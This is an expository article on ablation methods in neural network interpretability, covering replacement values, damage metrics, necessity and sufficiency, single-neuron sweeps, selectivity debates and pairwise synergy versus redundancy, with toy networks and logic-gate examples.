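# Finding what neurons do by removing them: single, pairwise and higher-order ablation, and the limits of sampling

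## What does it mean to remove a neuron, and what is measured?

In an ablation experiment, a researcher replaces the output of one part of a neural network with a value that carries no information about the current input, then measures how much worse the network performs. Researchers use ablation to learn which parts of a trained network an ability depends on and how well the parts can substitute for one another. Neuroscientists have the same idea, but Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that it is hard to silence a single cell in a living brain. In an artificial network, an experimenter can switch off any neuron or combination of neurons and then restore them.

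### The parts of a language model

Much recent ablation work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

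The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, between the text and the logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's first encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

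A layer has two blocks. The first contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's stream to another's. A head assigns weights to the tokens up to the current one, forms a weighted sum of what it extracts from their streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The heads in a block run independently. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model common in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

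The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately and contains the neurons. Neuron $j$ computes one number, its activation:

$$a_j = \varphi(w_j \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at that token, $w_j$ is the neuron's list of input weights, and $\varphi$ is a fixed function that maps negative values to zero or close to it. The neuron also has an output vector $v_j$, and the block adds $\sum_j a_j v_j$ to the stream. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. (Llama models multiply $a_j$ by a second weighted sum, but ablation works the same way.) Zeroing a neuron means setting $a_j = 0$, which removes its term from the sum and leaves the block's other terms unchanged. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does this at every token position except the first.

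Neuron activations are better units to ablate than single coordinates of the block's output, which come after the summing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of units that account for a grammatical behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The groups were about 100 times smaller with activations than with output coordinates. Arora, Wu and colleagues hypothesise that individual neurons are more natural units than the coordinates of a sum because $\varphi$ acts on each neuron separately.

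### One ablation run

Subject-verb agreement, the behaviour Arora and colleagues studied, makes a convenient example.

1. Choose the behaviour. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is".
2. Collect prompts that call for it. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to pick out neurons and 40 fresh pairs to test them.
3. Choose a metric, a number that is high when the model shows the behaviour. Here it is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
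4. Run the intact model on every prompt and record the metric.
5. Run it again, overwriting the unit's output with the replacement value (zero, an average, or something cleverer; the choice affects the result).
6. Subtract the second score from the first and average over the prompts.

In step 5, the model recomputes everything downstream of the unit from the altered stream. The difference therefore includes the unit's effects through later heads and neurons as well as what it adds directly to the output. The experimenter must also choose which tokens to intervene on, since a neuron has a separate activation at each one.

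Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use a strict definition of "uninformative" in which the replacement value must be statistically independent of the input. They also compare the ablated model's predictions with those of the intact model. A common alternative is to compare the ablated model's predictions with the correct answers.

The choice of metric can change the findings a good deal. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences that name two people and stop just before the name of the one receiving something. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The paper reports three metrics across 100,000 such sentences, and they respond very differently to damage: the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, the average difference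 between the two logits was 3.56, and the average probability of the right name was 49%.

Accuracy only records which name has the higher logit. On a prompt with a logit difference of 3.56, an ablation can reduce the difference by 3.5 without changing the model's answer, and a further reduction of 0.1 then changes it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore advise against using accuracy to measure how much each of many parts contributes, though they accept it for a final check on a whole group.

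They trust the logit difference most, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also recommends it. It is unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally. Because the residual stream is a sum, each part also tends to add a fixed amount to the difference, regardless of the other parts. But the difference can change for the wrong reason. Damage that flattens all the logits also lowers the wrong answer's logit, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

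Probabilities don't add in this way, which matters when testing whether two neurons depend on each other. Suppose only two answers are possible, and two parts each contribute 2 to a logit difference of 4. Removing either part lowers the difference by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4, so the effects add. But the probability of the right answer falls from 98% in the intact model to 88% with one part removed and 50% with both removed. The single losses are about 10 points each and the joint loss is 48, so the two parts look strongly dependent, but this apparent dependence comes entirely from the softmax.

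Log-probability, the logarithm of the right answer's probability, works better but hardly changes once that probability is near 1. Probability can also miss parts that lower the right answer's score. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored one head at a time in runs on altered prompts, which is the reverse of an ablation. When they altered the prompts by swapping names, they found both of the heads known to lower the right name's score using the logit difference, but only one using probability.

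The last common metric is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the entire output. If the intact model gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$ and the ablated model gives it $q_t$, the divergence is $\sum_t p_t \log(p_t/q_t)$. It is zero when the two outputs agree and positive otherwise, so it doesn't distinguish an ablation that improves the model from one that harms it. It also picks up many changes unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since each takes little compute compared with running the model.

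### Damage as a function on sets

Nothing in the procedure limits it to one unit. Let $N$ be all the units under study, and let $F(S)$ be the average score when the units in $S$ work normally and all the others are ablated. Wang and colleagues define their score this way, on subsets. The damage from ablating a set $M$ is then

$$D(M) = F(N) - F(N \setminus M)$$

so $D(\varnothing) = 0$, and $D(M)$ is negative when the network does better without $M$. The other quantities in this field are built from values of $D$: the effect of a single neuron, the interaction between two, the part of a group's damage that no smaller group accounts for.

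A small example network has three neurons. The prompts all have plural subjects, like "The parents", and the score is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Neurons 1 and 2 are in the first layer, and each outputs 1 when the subject is plural and 0 otherwise. Neuron 3 is in the second layer and outputs 1 if the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 add up to at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The score equals $a_1 + 3a_3$, where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$. The replacement value for a removed neuron is zero.

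| Ablated set $M$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | Score | $D(M)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| {1} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| {2} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| {3} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| {1, 2} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the row for {1, 2}, neuron 3 is not ablated, but it still outputs zero because it is recomputed from inputs that have been removed. Ablating neurons 1 and 2 separately has effects of 1 and 0, while ablating them together has an effect of 4. Joint effects can also exceed the sum of individual effects in real networks. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed well on the name task when they knocked out any single MLP block after the first, but that knocking out all of those blocks together destroyed its performance.

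### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of units is necessary for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that set is left working. So $S$ is necessary when $D(S)$ is large and sufficient when $D(N \setminus S)$ is small. These two values are in different rows of the table, and neither determines the other. Neuron 3 is close to necessary, since removing it lowers the score by 3 of the 4 points, but the score is 0 when only neuron 3 is left working. Neurons 2 and 3 together keep 3 of the 4 points, although removing neuron 2 alone does not lower the score.

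In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) explain that a part is necessary but not sufficient when it performs one step of a longer computation, and sufficient but not necessary when it duplicates work done elsewhere. They also refine the sufficiency test by requiring that a set of parts produce the behaviour when added to a minimal (possibly empty) network whose behaviour is already understood.

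Their own units were individual weights. In Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, they found a subnetwork that could nearly reproduce bigram predictions, which are guesses at the next token from the current token alone. It contained 0.17% of the model's weights, excluding those that encode and decode tokens. Its surprisals (negative log-probabilities) had a correlation of 0.959 with the true bigram values. Ablating subnetworks of this kind badly damaged the full models' predictions. This shows that the weights are necessary for predicting text in general, which is a different behaviour from the bigram guesses they are sufficient for.

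Arora and colleagues put both tests on a common scale. In terms of $D$, their two measures are

$$\text{faithfulness}(S) = 1 - \frac{D(N \setminus S)}{D(N)}, \qquad \text{completeness}(S) = 1 - \frac{D(S)}{D(N)}$$

and a perfect group scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. About 200 neurons came close to that on subject-verb agreement. The candidates were MLP neurons only, so the 200 suffice with the attention heads still running.

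A group of neurons can score perfectly on both measures and still omit a neuron that does the same job as one of its members. In the toy network, neurons 1 and 3 have a perfect faithfulness of $1 - 0/4 = 1$ and a perfect completeness of $1 - 4/4 = 0$, but the pair leaves out neuron 2, which detects the same thing as neuron 1 and keeps the score at 3 when neuron 1 is removed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes this problem for OR gates in general. Once one branch is in the group, adding the other brings no improvement, so a search that favours small groups can drop it. Wang and colleagues use "completeness" for a stricter requirement that does catch the omission, which is that the group and the whole network must still behave alike when any of the group's neurons are removed from both. If neuron 1 is removed from both, the group's score falls to 0 while the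 full network still scores 3.

Necessary and sufficient sets can also differ a lot in size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked the connections between components by estimated importance in four models. Cutting the top 20 brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four, while the sets sufficient to preserve the behaviour were often large. Such a result needs a control, because removing enough of any network will break it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), whose circuits are also sets of connections, compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and all 75 ranked at the top.

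### Importance and role

A neuron's role is what it computes from its input and passes on to later parts of the model. Its importance, $D(i)$, is a single number that measures how removing it affects the output. A large $D(i)$ means that the behaviour on these prompts depends on neuron $i$, but neurons with very different roles can have the same $D(i)$.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 in the toy network respond to nouns ending in "s" rather than to grammatical number. Every entry in the table for "The parents" would stay the same. Only prompts like "The children" or "The bus" would distinguish the two explanations.

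Parts with different jobs can also be equally necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the logit for "Prize" in response to the combination. Removing either one breaks the completion, so the damage alone isn't enough to tell that the head moves a word and the neuron recognises a phrase.

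Removing some neurons impairs everything the model does. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that altering a handful of neurons makes a language model collapse, while masking 1,000 neurons in neighbouring components causes only moderate drift. These neurons would have a large $D(i)$ for agreement, but also for arithmetic or French spelling, so it would be a mistake to call them agreement neurons.

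A neuron's selectivity, meaning how strongly it prefers one class of image, is also an unreliable guide to the effect of removing it. Barrett and colleagues review experiments on image classifiers in which selectivity had little relation to the accuracy lost. When the loss was measured for the worst-affected class, the correlation was significant but weak, about −0.22.

Researchers have needed other experiments to find out what a part does. Wang and colleagues located three heads with a large direct effect on the right name's score. They conjectured that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and tested this separately. The heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name, and the more weight a head gave a name, the more it raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). When each head was fed other names, the input name was among its top five outputs more than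 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. There is less evidence for a second kind of head, which they think detects repeated names. They checked where those heads attend in random text, but did not have time to run the tests they list of the heads' weights.

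## What does removing one neuron show, and where does it mislead?

The simplest ablation experiment on a whole network is a sweep, in which the experimenter ablates one neuron at a time, restoring each before ablating the next. For $n$ neurons, this takes $n$ runs plus one run of the intact network. The experimenter then ranks the neurons by their single effects $D(i)$. In the toy network, neuron 3 comes first, then neuron 1, then neuron 2.

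GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so removing each one in turn is tedious but possible. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752, and each run takes far more compute.

### Estimating every single effect at once

The software that trains a network can also compute a gradient, the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes. Suppose neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ on some prompt, the replacement value is $r_i$, and $f$ is the score on that prompt. If $f$ changed at a constant rate all the way from $a_i$ to $r_i$, the loss would be

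$$D(i) \approx (a_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

averaged over the prompts. With a replacement value of zero this is activation times gradient. One forward run and one backward pass give the gradient for every neuron, so the number of passes doesn't grow with $n$.

This is a first-order estimate, so it can be wrong when the score isn't linear in the activation. If a neuron has activation $a = 5$ and the score is $\max(0, a - 4)$, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 5, but zeroing the neuron only lowers the score from 1 to 0. If the score is $\min(a, 1)$ instead, the gradient and the estimate are both 0, although the true damage is again 1. Li and Janson object to gradient measures because they are local, and averaging over many inputs doesn't change that. When the metric is KL divergence from the intact model, the estimate is zero for every neuron, because the divergence has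 its minimum at the intact model and its gradient there is zero.

A common fix is to average the gradient over several points between the replacement value and the real activation. For $\max(0, a - 4)$, the gradient is 1 on a fifth of the path from 0 to 5 and 0 on the rest, so the average is 0.2, and 5 × 0.2 gives the correct damage of 1. Doing this for each neuron separately would take more computation than the sweep. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, use a version that shifts the whole input in steps from an altered prompt to the original and collects the gradients for all connections at each step. This also changes everything else in the network, so the result is still an estimate of each connection's own effect. They use it to shortlist connections, then check the shortlist with real ablations.

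### What to put in the neuron's place

A real ablation replaces the neuron's activation with some chosen value, and the ranking of neurons can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each add their activation directly to the logit difference. A's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1. B's is 10 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half.

| Replacement value | Effect of ablating A on a prompt's score | Effect of ablating B on a prompt's score |
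|---|---|---|
| Zero | falls by about 5 | falls by 10 on half of the prompts, no change on the rest |
| Mean over the prompts (5) | changes by at most 0.1 | falls by 5 on half, rises by 5 on half |
| Value from a random prompt | changes by at most 0.2 | falls by 10 on a quarter, rises by 10 on a quarter, no change on the rest |

Zero-ablating either neuron causes an average damage of 5, so A looks vital, but under mean ablation it looks idle. Park and colleagues explain the difference by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, so it measures the effect of losing the whole neuron, while mean ablation removes only the deviation and measures the effect of losing the neuron's information about the input. A's steady activation of 5 carries almost no information about the prompt, but the network was trained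 with it present and relies on it as it would on a constant.

Mean ablation can mislead in two ways. B's falls and rises cancel, so its average damage is 0 even though every prompt's score changed by 5. To avoid this, the experimenter has to average the absolute changes or use a metric, such as KL divergence, whose values cannot cancel. The mean also depends on the prompts used to compute it. In the toy network all prompts have plural subjects, so every neuron's mean is 1, the value it already has, and mean ablation would do no damage anywhere in the table. The prompts used for the mean have to include singular subjects too.

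Resampling, the last row of the table, inserts only values that the neuron really takes, but a value from another prompt can carry information about that prompt. Li and Janson want to measure only the harm from deletion, which is the loss of what the neuron carried about the present input. They separate this from spoofing, which is the harm from what the replacement adds, either because the network now treats the input as a different one or because the inserted value clashes with the rest of its activations.

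Many researchers limit spoofing by taking the replacement value from a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. Li and Janson point out that researchers must design new pairs for each task, and that some tasks may have no suitable pairs. The matched prompt also resembles the original, so the replacement value can still carry useful information about the original prompt.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), propose setting the removed neuron to its most common activation. They sort its activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin. They reason that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing it responds to, and that values far from this default add noise. The mean can be far from the default, as it is for neuron B, whose mean is 5 although it never outputs 5.

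They compared this "peak" ablation with the alternatives in four transformers, removing random sets of coordinates inside the attention heads rather than MLP neurons. The intact language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With half of the coordinates removed, it was correct 51.3% of the time under peak ablation, 49.7% with means, 48.0% with zeros and at most 27.0% with resampled values. In an image model, the peak, mean and zero results were statistically indistinguishable, and in RoBERTa, another text model, both zeros and means beat peaks once 90% of the coordinates were removed. Peak ablation's advantage is therefore small and doesn't hold in every model. Resampling did poorly partly because the values came from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text. The experiment also removed large random sets, so it provides little evidence of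 how a ranking of single neurons would change.

Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, lets the data choose the constant. For a unit $A$ in a model $\mathcal{M}$, let $\mathcal{M}_A(x, a)$ be the model's output on input $x$ with the unit fixed at $a$, and let $L$ be a measure of how far two outputs differ. The replacement value is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(\mathcal{M}_A(x, a),\, \mathcal{M}(x)\big)$$

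Gradient descent, starting from the mean, is used to find the constant that does the least damage. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage by this measure, so any extra damage from such a replacement is spoofing. Zero, the mean and the peak are all constants, so none of them can do better than the best constant. A resampled value is a random choice among constants, so its expected damage is an average over them, which can't be lower than the lowest.

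Li and Janson's main comparison of single-unit effects used GPT-2 small on the task of naming the person who receives something, with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units. For the median unit, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. If the argument about spoofing is right, most of what the older methods measured on this task was an artefact of the replacement. Optimal ablation minimises damage by design, so the low values alone don't show that it ranks units better. To test the rankings, they compared each method's ranking with the one from matched prompts. Optimal ablation agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This is decent evidence that its ranking is better, as far as one trusts matched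 prompts as the standard.

Optimal ablation takes more compute because it requires a separate optimisation for each unit in the sweep. The best constant also depends on what else is ablated, so a value fitted for one neuron alone may not be the best when its neighbours are ablated with it.

Which replacement value does more damage varies between networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They found that setting units to their mean did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, the reverse of the Mistral result. The units in those classifiers output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so zero is probably a common and harmless value for them.

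Park and colleagues found a different problem with mean ablation. They studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to write out its reasoning, and tested whether the attention heads that became active during this training mattered more than heads from the original model's circuit. In a pilot on problems from a school mathematics competition, mean ablation of five heads of either kind lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. They judged the mean a poor reference because the problems differ so much in length, content and stage of reasoning, and switched to zero ablation. In the main experiment, with between five and ten heads in each set, the score on the same competition fell from 66.2 to 59.0 when they zeroed the new heads, to 53.0 when they zeroed the original model's heads, and to 0 when they zeroed heads from a circuit for trivia questions.

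This result is hard to interpret. The two groups may matter equally, in which case the pilot gave the right answer. A method that separates groups more widely isn't necessarily more accurate, and the collapse to 0 could come from missing constants like neuron A's. Park and colleagues take a large drop under zeroing only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

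### Are selective neurons more important?

The best-known use of the single-ablation sweep concerns a question from neuroscience. Researchers had long singled out units that respond strongly to one kind of stimulus, on the assumption that such units explain what a network does. Morcos and colleagues tested whether these units matter more than others. They measured how selective each unit was with

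$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class of image and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean activation on all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then zeroed the units one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss on test images increased.

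Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity with the damage caused by removing it. They did this in a small network for handwritten digits and in two convolutional networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a feature map, which is all the outputs of one filter as it moves across the image. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 for the digits. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and warned that explaining networks through them could mislead.

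Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that overall accuracy is too coarse a measure. Their network recognised 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. When the classes are equally common, the overall drop is the average of the class drops, so a drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 moves it by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Some loss in the worst of 365 classes is expected by chance, but a loss this large is unlikely with 200 test images per class.

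Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity did predict how much removing it damaged the worst-hit class. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, call this correlation relatively weak because many highly selective units were unimportant even for single classes.

Comparing neurons from different layers can also mislead. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked neurons by selectivity and removed more and more of them in that order. Across a whole network, selectivity was a poor guide to the damage, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Within a single layer, the selective neurons were more important, at least in networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs. Both findings can hold because selectivity tends to rise with depth, while damage fell with depth in the networks of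 Morcos and colleagues. Pooling the layers can therefore hide or reverse a relationship that holds within each one, an effect called Simpson's paradox. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues also found no positive relationship within individual layers of their CIFAR-10 network. Perhaps the results differ because Amjad, Liu and Geiger removed many neurons rather than one, or because the networks were of different types.

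Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that removing single neurons can't show whether a network needs to learn selective ones, because training has already fitted the rest of the network to the neuron's presence. And if several neurons share a property, removing one may have little effect even if the property is important. They changed the training instead, adding a term to the objective that penalises or rewards selectivity. Penalising it improved one network's accuracy by over 2%. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% drop in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse.

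So image classifiers can do without class-selective units if training discourages such units. That is compatible with the bed detector, since an ordinarily trained network can depend on a unit that a differently trained one would never have developed. The 2018 result still supports a narrower conclusion than the original warning. In a trained classifier, a unit's selectivity is a bad predictor of how much overall performance will drop without it.

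### From "removal breaks it" to "this is what it is for"

The unit whose removal lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% responds to beds, which are common in youth hostels. Zhou and colleagues could tell this by looking at the images that activate the unit. From the ablation results alone, it would have been natural to mislabel it a "youth-hostel unit".

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this kind of inference on a machine that people understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the chip family used in the Apple I and the Atari game console. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one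 of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games.

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because removing it stops only that game. The transistors implement simple functions such as adding binary digits, and the games happen to use different ones. Testing three other games would probably produce a different list of "specific" transistors. The inference fails even though the lesions are perfectly clean, the chip is deterministic and the experimenters can test every part, so more precise ablations would not have helped.

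Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip performed the same arithmetic operation at every step, because a failure would then point to one function. A prompt set for a language model has the same weakness as a video game when it requires many abilities at once. After "The parents", for example, a model must identify the subject, retrieve its number and choose a verb form, and breaking any of these steps lowers the same score.

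### Adding up single effects

People often use a ranking by $D(i)$ to make decisions about groups, such as keeping the top hundred neurons for study or deleting the bottom half to make a model smaller. This assumes that damages add:

$$D(M) = \sum_{i \in M} D(i)$$

The two lowest-ranked neurons in the toy network break this rule, since their single effects add up to 1 but removing both causes damage of 4. Checking the total wouldn't reveal the error, because the three single effects add up to 4, which is also the damage from removing all three neurons.

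Amjad and colleagues found the same pattern in trained classifiers, where removing neurons cumulatively often did more damage than the sum of the single effects. They attribute this to redundancy, which is why they chose cumulative ablation. To find groups of units that a class depends on, Zhou and colleagues searched again after each removal for the unit whose loss would now hurt the class most, rather than relying on the original ranking. Removing five units chosen this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random sets of units had a negligible effect.

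The gradient shortcut can't detect this problem, because its estimate for a group is always the sum of its estimates for the members. For neurons 1 and 2 together, it would give 1 even with exact gradients.

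## What do synergy and redundancy mean for two neurons?

In the toy network, removing neurons 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 4, although their single effects add up to only 1. The 3 points left over are the pairwise interaction:

$$I(i,j) = D(i,j) - D(i) - D(j)$$

It takes four runs to measure: one of the intact network, one without $i$, one without $j$ and one without both. Writing each damage as a difference between two scores gives

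$$I(i,j) = F(N \setminus \{i\}) + F(N \setminus \{j\}) - F(N) - F(N \setminus \{i,j\})$$

For neurons 1 and 2, the interaction is 3 + 4 − 4 − 0 = 3. The other two pairs in the toy network have an interaction of 0. A positive interaction means super-additive damage, where removing both neurons does more damage than the two single effects added together. A negative interaction means sub-additive damage, where removing both does less damage than that sum.

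Grouping the same four scores differently makes the number easier to interpret:

$$I(i,j) = \big[F(N \setminus \{j\}) - F(N \setminus \{i,j\})\big] - \big[F(N) - F(N \setminus \{i\})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of ablating $i$ when $j$ is already gone, and the second is the effect of ablating $i$ in the intact network. The interaction is therefore how much losing one neuron changes the effect of losing the other. Ablating neuron 2 has no effect in the intact network but an effect of 3 once neuron 1 is gone. The effect of ablating neuron 1 also rises by 3, from 1 to 4, when neuron 2 is gone. Because of this symmetry, $I$ alone doesn't show which neuron is the backup, so the experimenter also has to look at the single effects.

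### Three logic gates

Suppose two neurons in the same layer each output a random bit, and the rest of the network computes a logic gate from the two bits. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1, an AND gate if both are, and an XOR gate ("exclusive or") if exactly one is. The metric is accuracy over the four equally likely pairs of bits, and ablating a neuron sets its output to 0.

| Gate | $D(1)$ | $D(2)$ | $D(1,2)$ | $I(1,2)$ |
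|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| AND | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| XOR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With neuron 1 zeroed, the OR gate outputs neuron 2's bit, which is wrong only for the input (1, 0). With both zeroed, it always outputs 0, which is wrong for three of the four inputs. In the AND gate, zeroing either neuron makes the output 0 for every input, so zeroing the other as well changes nothing. With one neuron zeroed, the XOR gate is wrong whenever that neuron's bit should have been 1. With both zeroed, it is wrong for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

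So super-additive damage marks neurons that can substitute for each other, while neurons that are both needed give sub-additive damage. Removing one neuron from an AND or XOR gate already breaks the computation, so removing the second adds little damage, even though one might expect neurons that work together to give super-additive damage.

In all three gates, the two neurons interact only on the input (1, 1), where the interaction is +1 for OR, −1 for AND and −2 for XOR. (In the XOR gate, removing either neuron alone makes the answer wrong, and removing both makes it right again.) On the other three inputs, at least one neuron already outputs 0, so ablating it does nothing. Similarly, any two neurons in the same layer have zero interaction on every prompt where either one already has its replacement value. Two neurons that are rarely active together can therefore interact strongly on a few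 prompts and still have an average interaction near zero. Neurons in different layers can interact even when the later one already has its replacement value, because removing the earlier one may switch the later one on.

The signs also depend on the replacement value. If an ablated neuron outputs 1 instead of 0, the OR gate's interaction becomes −0.25 and the AND gate's becomes +0.25, while the XOR gate's stays at −0.5. Fixing one bit at 1 forces the OR gate's output to 1, just as fixing one at 0 forces the AND gate's output to 0. Whether two neurons count as backing each other up therefore depends on how they are removed.

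### One quantity with conflicting names

Researchers don't agree on which sign to call synergy. candle-mi, an open-source library for studying language models, can ablate every pair of neurons in small recurrent networks. It takes the change in accuracy from ablating the pair and subtracts the two single changes. A change in accuracy is the negative of the damage, so the result is $-I$, and an OR gate would score −0.25. The code comments label negative scores as redundancy, in which each neuron compensates for the other's loss, and this agrees with the gates. They attribute positive scores to a ceiling effect, in which both neurons matter independently but the combined damage saturates. Positive scores can also occur because the neurons need each other, as in the AND gate.

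Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, use "synergy" in a way that clashes with this. They fine-tuned three language models to score passages against search queries, then looked for groups of MLP neurons that work together. One of their measures for a pair is Pairwise Ablation Synergy:

$$\phi(i,j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_{-\{i,j\}}(x) - \ell_{-i}(x) - \ell_{-j}(x) + \ell(x)\big]$$

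Here $\ell(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, and the subscript lists the ablated neurons. Multiplying out the minus sign gives $\ell_{-i} + \ell_{-j} - \ell - \ell_{-\{i,j\}}$, which is the four-run formula for $I$ with the logit as the score. The value is therefore positive for neurons that cover for each other. But Chowdhury and colleagues interpret positive values as neurons cooperating to produce information that neither could produce alone, and negative values as redundancy. The AND and XOR gates fit that description of cooperation, but their values are negative.

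In their appendix, they write the measure with the opposite sign, as $-I$, and explain that a positive value means that removing both neurons hurts more than the two single removals added together. That explanation is correct for the formula in the main text but not for the one in the appendix.

| Quantity, with accuracy as the score | OR | AND | Label for a positive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(i,j)$ | +0.25 | −0.25 | super-additive damage |
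| Change for the pair minus the single changes | −0.25 | +0.25 | sub-additive damage, a ceiling effect |
| Pairwise Ablation Synergy, main text | +0.25 | −0.25 | synergy |
| Pairwise Ablation Synergy, appendix | −0.25 | +0.25 | synergy |

There is a reasonable way to arrive at either label. Chowdhury and colleagues define a synergistic group as one whose combined contribution exceeds the sum of its parts. If a contribution is what the network loses when the neurons go, the OR pair meets this definition. If it is what the network gains when they come back, the AND pair does: starting with both ablated, restoring either one gains nothing, and restoring both gains 0.25. The interaction between gains is

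$$\big[F(N) - F(N \setminus \{i,j\})\big] - \big[F(N \setminus \{j\}) - F(N \setminus \{i,j\})\big] - \big[F(N \setminus \{i\}) - F(N \setminus \{i,j\})\big] = -I(i,j)$$

so a pair that exceeds the sum of its parts in one direction always falls short of it in the other. "Synergy" is ambiguous unless the writer also states whether the experiment removes neurons or restores them. If the main-text formula is the one they computed, the groups with high scores consist of neurons that back each other up. That would also explain why ablating a whole group did a lot of damage, as they report.

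Some measures called synergy involve no ablation. Chowdhury and colleagues' second measure multiplies the correlation between two neurons' activations by $1 - |\cos(W_i, W_j)|$, where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the neurons' output vectors. Two neurons that always fire together and have perpendicular output vectors get the highest possible value, 1. Yet each neuron's activation determines the other's, which people usually call redundancy.

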